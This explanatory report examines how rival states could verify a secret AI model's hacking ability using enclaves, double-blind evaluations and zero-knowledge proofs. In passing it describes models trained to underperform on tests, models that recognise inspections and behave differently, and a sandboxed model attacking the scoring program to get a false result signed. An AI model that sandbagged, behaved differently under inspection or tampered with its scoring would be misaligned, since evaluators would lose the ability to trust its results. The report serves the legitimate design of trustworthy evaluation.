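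An evaluator that brought its own computers could load the model's weights itself, check them against a hash A had published, and disconnect the machines from everything else. It would then know which file it was testing and that no human was helping the model. But the evaluator would be holding the weights, so A would have to trust it with the whole capability.

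## How can one question be answered about a secret model and nothing else?

The test could run on a machine that neither state could look inside and that released only the result. State A would then not have to trust an evaluator with its weights, and State B could keep its tasks secret. The two states would still have to agree on what the machine may release, and each would need a way to check the other's part in the test.

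*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework for arrangements like this. An information flow has structured transparency to the extent that it follows rules agreed beforehand about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets its handler learn that a bag is safe without learning what is in it.

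### What the machine has to guarantee

The framework has five components. The table applies them to A's weights and B's tasks.

| Component | Guarantee | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The machine can use the weights and the tasks without showing either to the other state | B copies the model, or A reads the tasks and trains on them |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the result to the weights or the tasks | B learns A's methods from a detailed result, or A learns what B's tasks contain |
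| Input verification | Each state can check what the other has supplied | A supplies a different model, or B supplies tasks that no model could solve |
| Output verification | Both states can check that the result came from the agreed test | Whoever runs the machine makes up the result |
| Flow governance | Neither state can change the rules alone | A stops a test that is going badly, or B adds questions after seeing the answers |

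When AISI tests a company's model over a network connection, the company's weights have input privacy but AISI's tasks do not, because the company's computers receive them in readable form. AISI also has no input verification, which it would gain by loading the weights on its own computers, but the company would then lose input privacy.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues trace such trade-offs to a few recurring problems. The copy problem is that the owner of some data can't control how other people use it once they have a copy. Model weights are an extreme case. The bundling problem is that people often can't share one fact without sharing others. A driving licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but also shows their other details. A full record of an attack proves that the model succeeded, but also reveals how. A neutral inspector who sees everything can get around both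 problems, but then someone has to oversee the inspector.

The framework concerns how to enforce a flow of information and leaves open what people ought to share. A and B would have to negotiate that. For example, they might agree that B may ask about attacks on office networks but not on power stations.

### Why the tester has secrets too

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for secure testing protect the model's owner and neglect the tester. They define P as the set of information that the owner (A) wants to keep from the tester (B), and R as the set that B needs from A for its test. If P and R overlap, there is a privacy problem. If A also needs something that B wants to keep secret, the problem is mutual.

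A wants to keep its model's weights secret, but B needs to test them, preferably with the safeguards off. A also needs assurance that B's test does only what the two states agreed. The obvious way to get it is for A to watch the test, but that would expose B's tasks.

Leaked tasks lose their value because a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of 31 models. A state that wanted to look strong could train its model on the answers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the opposite danger, that a developer could train its model to underperform on particular tasks. Knowing the tasks in advance could therefore help A fake either a lower or an upper bound.

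Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars recognised the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and it let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. A would still control the model, and it wouldn't even need software to recognise a test because it would know when one was taking place.

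Hacking tasks themselves can also be sensitive. If B built a task around a flaw it had never disclosed, A could use the flaw. If B modelled a task on one of A's own networks, A would learn how much B's spies knew about that network.

The objection to secret tasks is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they haven't seen. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, but rival states may not have a body that both would accept. A could instead ask B to submit 20 sealed tasks, open ten at random to check that they are fair, and let the machine use the other ten. If five of the 20 were unfair, A would have less than a 2 per cent chance of opening none of them. B would have to give up ten tasks for each test.

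### How much can B learn from a yes or no?

If the machine answers only yes or no, one answer carries on average at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. The average is a full bit only if B thought both answers equally likely. If B was already 90 per cent sure of a yes, it is 0.47 bits.

B could learn much more by asking again. Suppose that A's model completes an average of 22.3 of the 32 steps on the AISI range, and that B can use the machine to check whether the average reaches any threshold. B starts with 16 and gets a yes, then tries 24 (no), 20 (yes), 22 (yes) and 23 (no). After these five answers, B knows that the average is between 22 and 23. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers narrow it to about 0.03 of a step. If the average comes from ten attempts, it has only 321 possible values, so nine questions are always enough for B to find the exact one.

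A might have agreed to ten questions because it thought they would reveal very little. But with an exact score, B could measure the gap between A's model and its own, and repeat the questions every few months to see how fast A was improving.

A can limit this by making B name all its thresholds before getting any answers, so that B can't use one answer to choose the next question. Ten evenly spaced thresholds then divide the 32 steps into only eleven bands, each almost three steps wide.

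Fixing the questions in advance helps less if they concern different things. Ten questions about ten unrelated tasks can give B ten bits of information, even if B chose them in advance. A therefore needs to limit the total number of answers about a model, since *n* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. The limit should include answers given to B's allies and to any third-party evaluator, because B might be able to combine them with the answers it receives itself.

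Overlapping questions can reveal how the model did on individual tasks. B might ask whether the model solves at least seven of ten tasks, then replace one task and ask again. If the answer changes from yes to no, and the model's results on the other nine tasks are the same both times, B knows that the model solved the task it removed, failed the one it added, and solved exactly six of the other nine. To prevent this, the states could agree that B must use all new tasks for each question.

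B can also learn from a missing answer. If A can withdraw from a test after seeing how it is going, B will probably treat a withdrawal as evidence against A's claim, so A should have to accept or refuse each question before the test starts. B can learn from the time an answer takes too, since a success after one hour suggests a stronger model than a success after two days. The machine should therefore hold every answer until an agreed time.

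B also needs some protection from repeated tests. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention a developer that tried 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. A model with a 5 per cent chance of passing B's test would pass at least once in 27 attempts about 75 per cent of the time. That pass would be genuine, but B would overestimate how reliably the model could repeat it. The machine should therefore report how many attempts A made.

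Adding random noise to a published statistic is a common way to protect the information behind it. Differential privacy, the main method of this kind, strictly limits what anyone can infer about a single record. It could help B hide the effect of one task on the total score. It is less useful to A, because A wants to hide the score itself, and enough noise to do that would also make the answer less convincing.

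Even a generous allowance of yes-or-no answers reveals far less than a transcript. One token from GLM-5's vocabulary of 154,880 can carry just over 17 bits. At that rate, a transcript as long as the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 73.1 million tokens, could carry up to about 158 megabytes. Ordinary text carries much less, but a hostile test program with access to the weights could hide pieces of the weights in the transcript. About 9,400 such transcripts could hold all the weights of a model the size of GLM-5. Copying those weights through yes-or-no answers would take about 12 trillion questions.

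Limiting the number of bits doesn't control what they reveal. If A can't read B's test program, a yes might mean that the model finished the attack, or that it output the name of one of A's secret weapons projects. The states could keep the tasks secret but agree on the scoring program. On Zero Energy, for example, that program would only have to compare two password hashes. B could still hide a question about the weapons project in a secret task, so the agreement would reduce the risk without removing it.

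Short answers also make mistakes harder to find. Nobody could have identified the router fault on Zero Energy from the scores alone. The machine could keep an encrypted record of every run and publish its hash, so that A and B could open the record together if they disagreed about a result. They would need to agree beforehand on what would justify opening it, because B could otherwise dispute every result to read the transcripts.

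### How inspectors can check a warhead without seeing inside

Arms-control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. Radiation from a warhead can show that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement may also reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only the outcome, often as a red or green light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. The devices were meant to check whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

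Each light gives a yes-or-no answer at a fixed threshold. Making both sides trust the device is harder. The host could rig it to show green for anything, and the inspectors could hide a recorder in it. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host won't let the inspectors take it away to examine. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart beforehand.

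*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes a method that avoids recording the secret. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues cite it as an example of arms-control researchers borrowing from cryptography. The inspectors first need one warhead they are confident is genuine, such as one they picked at random from a deployed missile. The host then shows that another warhead matches it.

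The host places each warhead between a source of neutrons and a set of detectors. Some parts of a warhead block more neutrons than others, so the raw counts would form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 5,000. The host starts a detector at 3,200 if a genuine warhead would let 1,800 neutrons through to it, and at 4,400 if only 600 would get through. When a genuine warhead is tested, every detector ends at about 5,000, and the inspectors see a uniform image that reveals nothing about the design.

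The readings vary at random by about the square root of the total, here 71. The starting counts also vary at random, so that the pattern of noise doesn't reveal the design either. If the host had replaced a heavy part with a lighter one, and 2,100 neutrons came through instead of 1,800, that detector would read about 5,300, which is above the expected total by more than four times the normal variation.

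The host might try to set the detectors' starting counts to suit a fake. It therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the other one. If the host has prepared one set for the fake, the inspectors have an even chance of putting it behind the genuine warhead, where the readings will be wrong. The host would get through ten rounds less than once in a thousand attempts. Glaser and his co-authors tested the method in computer simulations, and a team that included Glaser and Goldston later demonstrated it on blocks of metal.

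A test of a secret model could work in much the same way, with the weights in place of the warhead and B's tasks in place of the neutrons. B would learn whether the model passed but nothing about how it was built. B could identify the model more easily than inspectors can identify a warhead, because matching hashes show that two files are the same.

The comparison with warheads fails when B asks what a pass means for A's arsenal. A warhead is one physical object, so inspectors can seal it, follow it to the plant where A dismantles it, and know that A has one fewer. A can copy a model's weights before a test, so B would gain nothing by watching A delete the copy the machine tested. A could also train the model further the next day, whereas rebuilding a warhead takes a factory.

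A warhead's composition also stays the same whoever handles it, while the same weights can score very differently with another scaffold or a larger token budget. Some models can also recognise an inspection and behave differently, which a warhead can't. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

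### The first double-blind tests of AI models

In a double-blind evaluation, the tester cannot see the weights and the owner cannot see the tasks. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing private data, organised an early trial of this in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report using public material in place of both sides' secrets. The model was GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and the test was five entries from a biology dataset. Both went into a secure enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest was spent agreeing and approving what to run.

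Even if the test had used real secrets, neither side could have kept all of them hidden, because the tester could see the model's architecture and Anthropic could read AISI's testing code, according to Beers and Toner (2025) in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.

Google and its partners repeated the exercise with a secret model and secret prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the tests on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues describe them in a technical report. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights it does not publish. For one test, the benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The AI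 Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and judged them.

Singapore's AI safety institute ran the other test, using its own prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither tester could see the weights and that Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

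AVERI's test ran in an enclave on Google's cloud, on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the approvals. Trask, Messing and colleagues set out a procedure in which each side first checks a signed statement of what software the enclave is running, then uploads its files and reviews the other side's code. The enclave runs the code only when both sides have approved it, and sends the result to whichever side they have chosen. Either side can black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

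Trask, Messing and colleagues published neither scores nor the number of prompts. The pilot is therefore evidence that separate organisations can run such a test, but readers can learn little about Gemini from it.

Its output privacy would also be too weak for A. AVERI's staff had to read the model's full responses to judge whether they were harmful, and in a hacking test those responses would contain A's methods of attack. The prompts about cyberattacks tested what the model was willing to write, which is much simpler than having it attack a network. To run the 32-step range double-blind, the enclave would have to protect a whole simulated network as well as the model.

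Size is another obstacle, because a model as large as GLM-5 would not fit on one chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step, but Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had already warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could leak information about the model.

Governments are nonetheless interested. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on tests whose data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. Isaac and colleagues also name cybersecurity as a field where double-blind tests would be especially useful.

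Rival states would have the most trouble with how the pilot handled verification. Google's software included proprietary components that the engineers could not replace within the project, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published code, and a Google service both signed and verified the statement of what the enclave was running. Whoever hosts an enclave can also switch it off, but has no other special powers.

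Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. AVERI was willing to rely on a company that had volunteered for the test. If A held all three roles, B would again have to take A's word for the result.

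## Can hardware vouch for a test?

B would be better off if the machine itself could show what it had run. Some processors can sign a statement about their own software, using a secret key that the machine's owner can't read. B could check that statement even if the machine were in A's data centre, but would then be trusting the chip's manufacturer instead of A.

The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip creates another key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Trask and colleagues explain that an owner who inspected the memory would therefore find only encrypted data. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the chip also turns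 off debugging features inside the enclave, because they would let the owner watch or alter a running program.

### A signed test, step by step

Suppose A and B have both read and approved the software that will run B's tasks on A's model. When A's machine starts the enclave, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before loading it, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. Together, these hashes form the enclave's measurement. If A changed one line in any layer, the measurement would change.

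B then sends the enclave a new random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the measurement, a process called remote attestation. Without the random number, A could save a report from a session with the correct software, then load different software and send B the old report. The report also contains a public encryption key that the enclave has just generated. Only the enclave holds the matching private key, so only it can read what the two states encrypt with the public key.

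Both states check the signature, the version of the chip's firmware and the measurement. The measurement is a string of characters, so B has to know which software should produce it. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file. B can then compile the code, calculate the measurement and compare it with the one in the report. Without this comparison, B would know that the machine was running some fixed software, but not which software.

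A now encrypts the weights and sends them to the enclave, and B does the same with the tasks. A can see B's encrypted files arrive on its machine but can't open them. The enclave hashes everything it receives and runs the test. The chip then signs a final record that ties the hashes of the weights, the tasks and the test program to the result. When the enclave shuts down, its memory key disappears, and nobody can recover what the enclave held.

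B can compare the hash of the weights in this record with the one A published earlier. If they match, B knows which file produced the result. B also knows that no human operator helped, provided the approved software gave nobody a way to intervene. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins, which would let an administrator change the code after the chip had signed its report.

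### The Cambridge prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version of this procedure at the University of Cambridge. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had too little memory for a large model and could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models. They therefore chose Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and rounded each of its 8 billion weights to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU, a multiple-choice test), summarising and toxic conversations. The table compares the rounded model in the enclave, the same rounded model on ordinary processors, and the unrounded model on a GPU.

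| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Each token cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with four ordinary cores outside an enclave, so it measures the cost of doing without a GPU. The enclave made the model only about 10 per cent slower, but it roughly doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to get the same four cores.

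Schnabl and colleagues attribute the lower MMLU score to the rounding and to a shorter limit on how much text the model could handle at once. The enclave doesn't explain the gap, since the rounded model did about as badly outside it.

The prototype shows that the procedure works on short written questions, but it was far too slow for a hacking test. At 1.84 tokens a second, a model would need about 21 months to write the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for one attempt at the 32-step range, compared with less than six days on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times the cost of ordinary GPU use.

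The method also works for a model too large to test whole. An enclave makes a rounded copy itself, and the chip signs a record linking the copy's hash to the original's. B can then be sure the copy came from A's full model. If the copy passed B's test, that would prove a lower bound on the full model's ability, but a failure might be due to the rounding.

### Sealing a model with 744 billion weights

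Newer Nvidia GPUs also have a sealed mode. In 2026, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain tried it on GLM-5.1, a successor to GLM-5 of about the same size, using eight H200 chips. Alejandro Tlaie led the work, which followed up his proposals with Farrell for giving evaluators deeper access to models. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that sealing slowed the model by 33 to 38 per cent while evaluators recorded its activations. They put the usual slowdown in ordinary use at 5 to 7 per cent.

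The difference comes from how a GPU receives its instructions. The GPU calculates at full speed in sealed mode, but everything that passes between it and the ordinary processor has to be encrypted. Software normally records the hundreds of instructions for one token and replays them with a single command. The interpretability software can't copy out activations during a replay, so the processor has to send each instruction separately over the encrypted link.

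For GLM-5.1, the slowdown was 6.7 per cent in ordinary use and 33.4 per cent with the interpretability software. The 38 per cent figure seems to come from another model in the same table. On that model, the interpretability software made each run take about 3.5 times as long with the sealed mode off, so looking inside the model added far more time than sealing it did.

These figures warrant some caution because Tinfoil, which published them, sells the platform Pour Demain used. Tlaie now works for OpenMined, which develops software for the same purpose. OpenMined argues that deep outside audits are now physically and economically feasible, and that the remaining obstacle is institutional design.

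Tinfoil's later measurements are less favourable, which makes them easier to believe. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that sealing Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips increased the time per token by between about 1 per cent and more than 100 per cent. The largest increases occurred when software that Nvidia had not adapted to the sealed mode was handling few requests at once. A hacking test with only a few attempts running in parallel could come close to that case. But even a doubling would only turn a 15-hour attempt into a 30-hour one, a delay that a state could easily accept.

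The choice of chip affects secrecy more than cost. Verma and Drean note that in sealed mode, the H200's generation doesn't encrypt the links between GPUs, while Blackwell does. The eight H200s running GLM-5.1 constantly exchange partial results over those links. If A kept the machine and could tap the links, it might learn something about B's tasks.

### What the signature leaves out

A valid record proves that a particular file got a particular score on a particular set of tasks, but not that the tasks were any good. If AISI had run Zero Energy in an enclave, the chip would have signed the perfect scores even with the router fault. Attestation also can't reveal mistakes in the scoring program, because it shows only that the machine ran the program both states had approved.

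The record doesn't show whether the model tried, either. If A had trained its model to fail hacking tasks, an enclave would produce a genuine record of the failure. The model's activations might reveal such training, and *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard way for evaluators to study them without seeing the weights. The proposed design also limits what can leave the enclave. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for use but says the evaluation tools still have to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist.

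A cyber range is much harder to seal than the lists of prompts in the Cambridge prototype and the Gemini tests, because it also needs simulated computers and the tools that the model uses to attack them. If the range stayed outside the enclave and A ran it, A could weaken the defences. If B ran it, B could record the attacks and learn A's methods.

The two states could put the range in an enclave too, perhaps a separate one with an encrypted connection to the model's. Each enclave would check the other's attestation before exchanging any data. But a realistic company network runs a lot of commercial software whose source code isn't public. The states could agree on the hash of a copy of Windows, for example, but they could not compile it themselves or check that it contained nothing hidden. The machine's owner might also learn something from the timing and size of the messages between the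 enclaves, even without reading them.

Code written during the test is also a problem. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a single check at start-up, but a model attacking a network may write and run its own programs for hours afterwards, and nobody can approve those in advance. Schnabl and colleagues confine the model and the test code to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the enclave, so that neither can tamper with the rest. That is a sensible precaution with any model, but this one specialises in getting past such barriers. A could train it to attack the scoring program, and if it succeeded, the chip would sign the false score.

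### When the prover keeps the machine

A would normally insist on keeping the machine because it has more to lose if the enclave fails. B could replace leaked tasks by writing new ones, but A could not undo a leak of its weights. However, keeping the machine would also give A the best opportunity to tamper with it.

Enclaves were not designed for that situation. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four kinds of attacker: another customer on a shared machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. The last group includes anyone with great power to coerce suppliers. In a test on its own premises, A would be both the administrator and the person with physical access. If the manufacturer were also in A's territory, A might be able to act as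 the fourth kind of attacker too.

Chip makers promise much less protection than that. ANSSI notes that they explicitly exclude physical attacks and compromised supply chains from the threats their enclaves are meant to resist. It also considers enclaves too weak to withstand targeted attacks by a hostile administrator, even one who never touches the hardware. It advises users who face such an administrator to find a provider they trust or to run their own machines under physical guard. None of the leading enclave platforms had gone through Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying security products.

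In research published in 2025 and 2026, academic teams defeated enclave protections by physically attacking the hardware. ANSSI warns that such attacks can extract the keys that attestation depends on, which would void all of its guarantees. If A obtained a chip's signing key, it could invent a result for a test that never took place and sign it, and the result would pass all of B's checks. A state has far more money and time for this than a university laboratory, and it could keep its method secret.

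The French position may be compatible with the claim that enclaves are ready for use, because how secure an enclave must be depends largely on who might attack it. An AI company and its outside auditor would probably both suffer commercially if they were caught attacking the hardware, so an enclave that makes cheating difficult may be good enough for them. B, however, has to consider a state that might deceive it about a weapon and would expect to get away with it.

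Some of ANSSI's objections concern cloud services, so they would matter less to A and B, which would probably use dedicated machines anyway. ANSSI found that no cloud company let its customers check every layer of software that loads when a virtual machine starts, and Google's double-blind pilot had a similar gap. Customers with dedicated machines can already close this gap if they have expert engineers, but using dedicated machines still wouldn't protect the hardware from its owner.

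Checking for known weaknesses would help a little. The attestation report gives the firmware version, so B could reject any chip that lacked the latest fixes. But B can't check for flaws that only A knows about. If A's model is as good at finding vulnerabilities as A claims, A may have used it to look for them in the enclave's software before the test.

### Whose chip would China believe?

Even if A never touched the hardware, B would have to trust the manufacturer. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon, which make the main enclave products, are all American. Trask and colleagues argue that the guarantees fail only if the manufacturer colludes with whoever runs the machine. A company renting a cloud server can reasonably assume that they won't collude. But if the United States were testing its own model for China's benefit, the US government would control the machine and have legal power over the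 manufacturer, so Chinese officials would have good reason to worry about collusion.

They also couldn't rule it out by reading the code, because the chip's lowest layers of firmware are closed-source and nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues reply that this firmware is the same for every customer, so a dishonest operator can't use it to target one victim. That reassures ordinary customers, but a spy agency might accept a hidden weakness in every chip if it planned to exploit that weakness only once, against China.

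Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification Tech* links China's scepticism about Western verification technology to a 2025 dispute in which Nvidia faced a rebuke after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. The proposal was about where chips went after export, not about testing models. But if Washington can require functions that let it locate or disable a chip, Beijing can reasonably ask what else it could require. Washington would have the same worry about a signature from a Chinese chip.

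American chips are more useful for testing a Chinese model than an American one. If China tested its own model on American chips in a Chinese building, American officials would have some reason to believe the signature, though China might physically tamper with the chips. China would mainly worry that the chips might leak the model's weights, but it could reduce that risk by cutting every connection except the one needed to send out the short result. If the United States tested its own model on American chips, China would worry that the signature was false, and isolating the machine would not address that.

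### Sharing the trust

The states could repeat the test on chips from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this so that each party can later choose which attestation to believe, but they warn that one broken enclave would be enough to leak the secrets. Suppose each of three types of chip has an independent 10 per cent chance of a hidden weakness. The chance that all three are weak, so that A could forge three matching records, is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one is weak, and could leak the weights or the tasks, is 27 per cent. If A had physical access to all three machines, the risks would not be independent, and B would gain less than these figures suggest.

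Making B more confident in the result would therefore weaken secrecy, mostly A's. A might accept more machines if they were all in its own building with no outside connections. A leak inside the building would then reveal B's tasks but not give B the weights, so B would be taking the extra risk.

There are also few manufacturers to choose from. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* describes support for enclaves among AI chips as fragmented and notes that Google's AI chips (TPUs) did not yet have it in late 2025. Using chips from three American suppliers would protect China against one company's mistake, but not against an order from the US government. China would want at least one chip from a country it trusted, and the Americans would have to decide whether to trust that chip with their weights.

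*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not need a chip that both sides trust. Fast hardware that nobody has to trust does the heavy computing, while small, simple devices handle the tasks on which security depends, such as hashing, comparing results and controlling what information gets out. Experts could inspect such a device much more thoroughly than a modern GPU. In a test of A's model, for example, each state could build its own device and place it on the only line out of the room. A result would leave only if both devices allowed it. The devices would limit leaks, but the states would still need a way to check that the fast hardware had calculated correctly.

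Joint custody deals with physical tampering more directly. The states could buy ordinary machines from commercial stock, pick some at random to take apart, and lock the rest in a room that neither could enter alone. Both sides would protect the machines with guards, seals and cameras until the test was over. Harack and colleagues discuss secure enclosures of several sizes for this kind of verification. A hacking test might last only a few days, so joint guarding would be much easier than permanently monitoring a data centre. Afterwards, A would probably want to destroy any part that had held its weights, while B would want to examine the parts for signs of tampering. They would have to agree on a procedure before the test, perhaps letting B inspect the machines under A's supervision before A destroyed them.

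At a neutral site, neither rival would control the machine. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that Europe build verification infrastructure and act as a trusted third party, because Europe is outside the direct competition between the United States and China. However, Chinese officials might not regard Europe as neutral, since many European states are American allies. The host would also gain the physical access that ANSSI warns about, and A would have to send its encrypted weights abroad. Moving the machine would not change who made the chip, so a neutral site works best with joint custody and, if possible, chips that both states have examined.

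Both states would have more reason to trust any of these arrangements if hostile experts had first tried to break it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial at a government-funded research institute, where an independent team attacks the company's verification system. The institute writes the attack plan without showing it to Lucid in advance. A and B could each attack spare copies of the test machine for several months before agreeing to use it. But a state that found a weakness would be tempted to hide it, approve the machine and exploit it during the real test. Outside teams would therefore have to attack the machine too, and the reward for reporting a flaw would have to exceed what either state would pay them for it.

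## Can a mathematical proof replace trust in hardware?

A zero-knowledge proof would let B check a result without trusting anyone's chip. A could run its model on any machines it liked, without giving B access to them, and send B the output with a proof that a particular weights file produced it. If A had used other weights, or if a human had written part of the output, the proof would fail even if A fully controlled the hardware.

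A first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of arithmetic rules, called constraints, which all hold only if every step is correct. After running the model, A produces a proof that the numbers from that run satisfy the constraints. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

### A proof for one small layer

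Suppose A's secret model is a single layer of two units, one with the weights 2 and −3 and the other with 1 and 3. Both states know that the input is (3, 4). The units' sums are 2 × 3 − 3 × 4 = −6 and 1 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 15. Both units are ReLUs, which replace negative sums with zero, so the layer's output is (0, 15).

To check the sums without repeating the work, B waits until A has committed to the weights and the sums, then picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7. A multiplies the first unit's weights by 5 and the second's by 7, adds the results, and sends B the total, 5 × (2, −3) + 7 × (1, 3) = (17, 6). B applies these combined weights to the input and gets 17 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 75. B then combines the claimed sums in the same way and gets 5 × (−6) + 7 × 15 = 75, which matches. If A had claimed 16 instead of 15, the second result would have been 82.

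One such check covers a layer with any number of units, but it works only if A can't predict the random numbers. If A had known that B would pick 5 and 7, it could have claimed sums of 1 and 10, which are both wrong but still combine to 75. In published proofs, the random numbers usually come from a hash of A's commitments, so B doesn't need to be present.

B also has to know that (17, 6) comes from the committed weights. Before committing to each unit's weights, A encodes them with an error-correcting code. The code doubles the length of each list of numbers and makes any two different lists disagree in more than half of their places. B encodes (17, 6) in the same way and compares it with A's committed lists at random places. With twenty comparisons, B would miss a false reply less than once in a million times.

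The ReLU step is not addition or multiplication. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) explains that proof systems usually handle such steps with a table of every permitted input-output pair. The ReLU table includes (−6, 0) and (15, 15), but not (−6, 6).

A proof system is complete if an honest prover with a true claim always passes, and sound if a false claim almost never passes. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. The small example is complete and very nearly sound, but it is not zero-knowledge. If B repeated the check with 1 and 2, A would reply with (4, 3), and B could solve the equations for all four weights. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by mixing random numbers into everything the prover reveals.

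Proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. If the prime were 97, then 15 and 112 would count as the same number, and A could claim either. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) rules this out by keeping every quantity in the model below a prime of about two billion. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly with the order of operations. A therefore has to build a whole-number version of its model before proving anything.

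### From 250,000 weights to 400 billion

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of this method for test results. The software converts a model into constraints, runs it on a set of test questions and proves each answer. The owner can publish all the answers with their proofs, or use a further proof to reveal only the overall score. The second option would suit A better, but it takes more computing, and someone has to check the scoring code.

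The method was slow. A proof took 0.3 seconds for a network with 3,600 weights, but 46 minutes for a language model with only 250,000 weights, which also required a 219-gigabyte file of setup data. South and colleagues had to produce a separate proof for each token.

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 46 minutes for one token | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds |
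| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 6.5 minutes for a full run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). zkLLM can also prove a run of a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens in under 15 minutes, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

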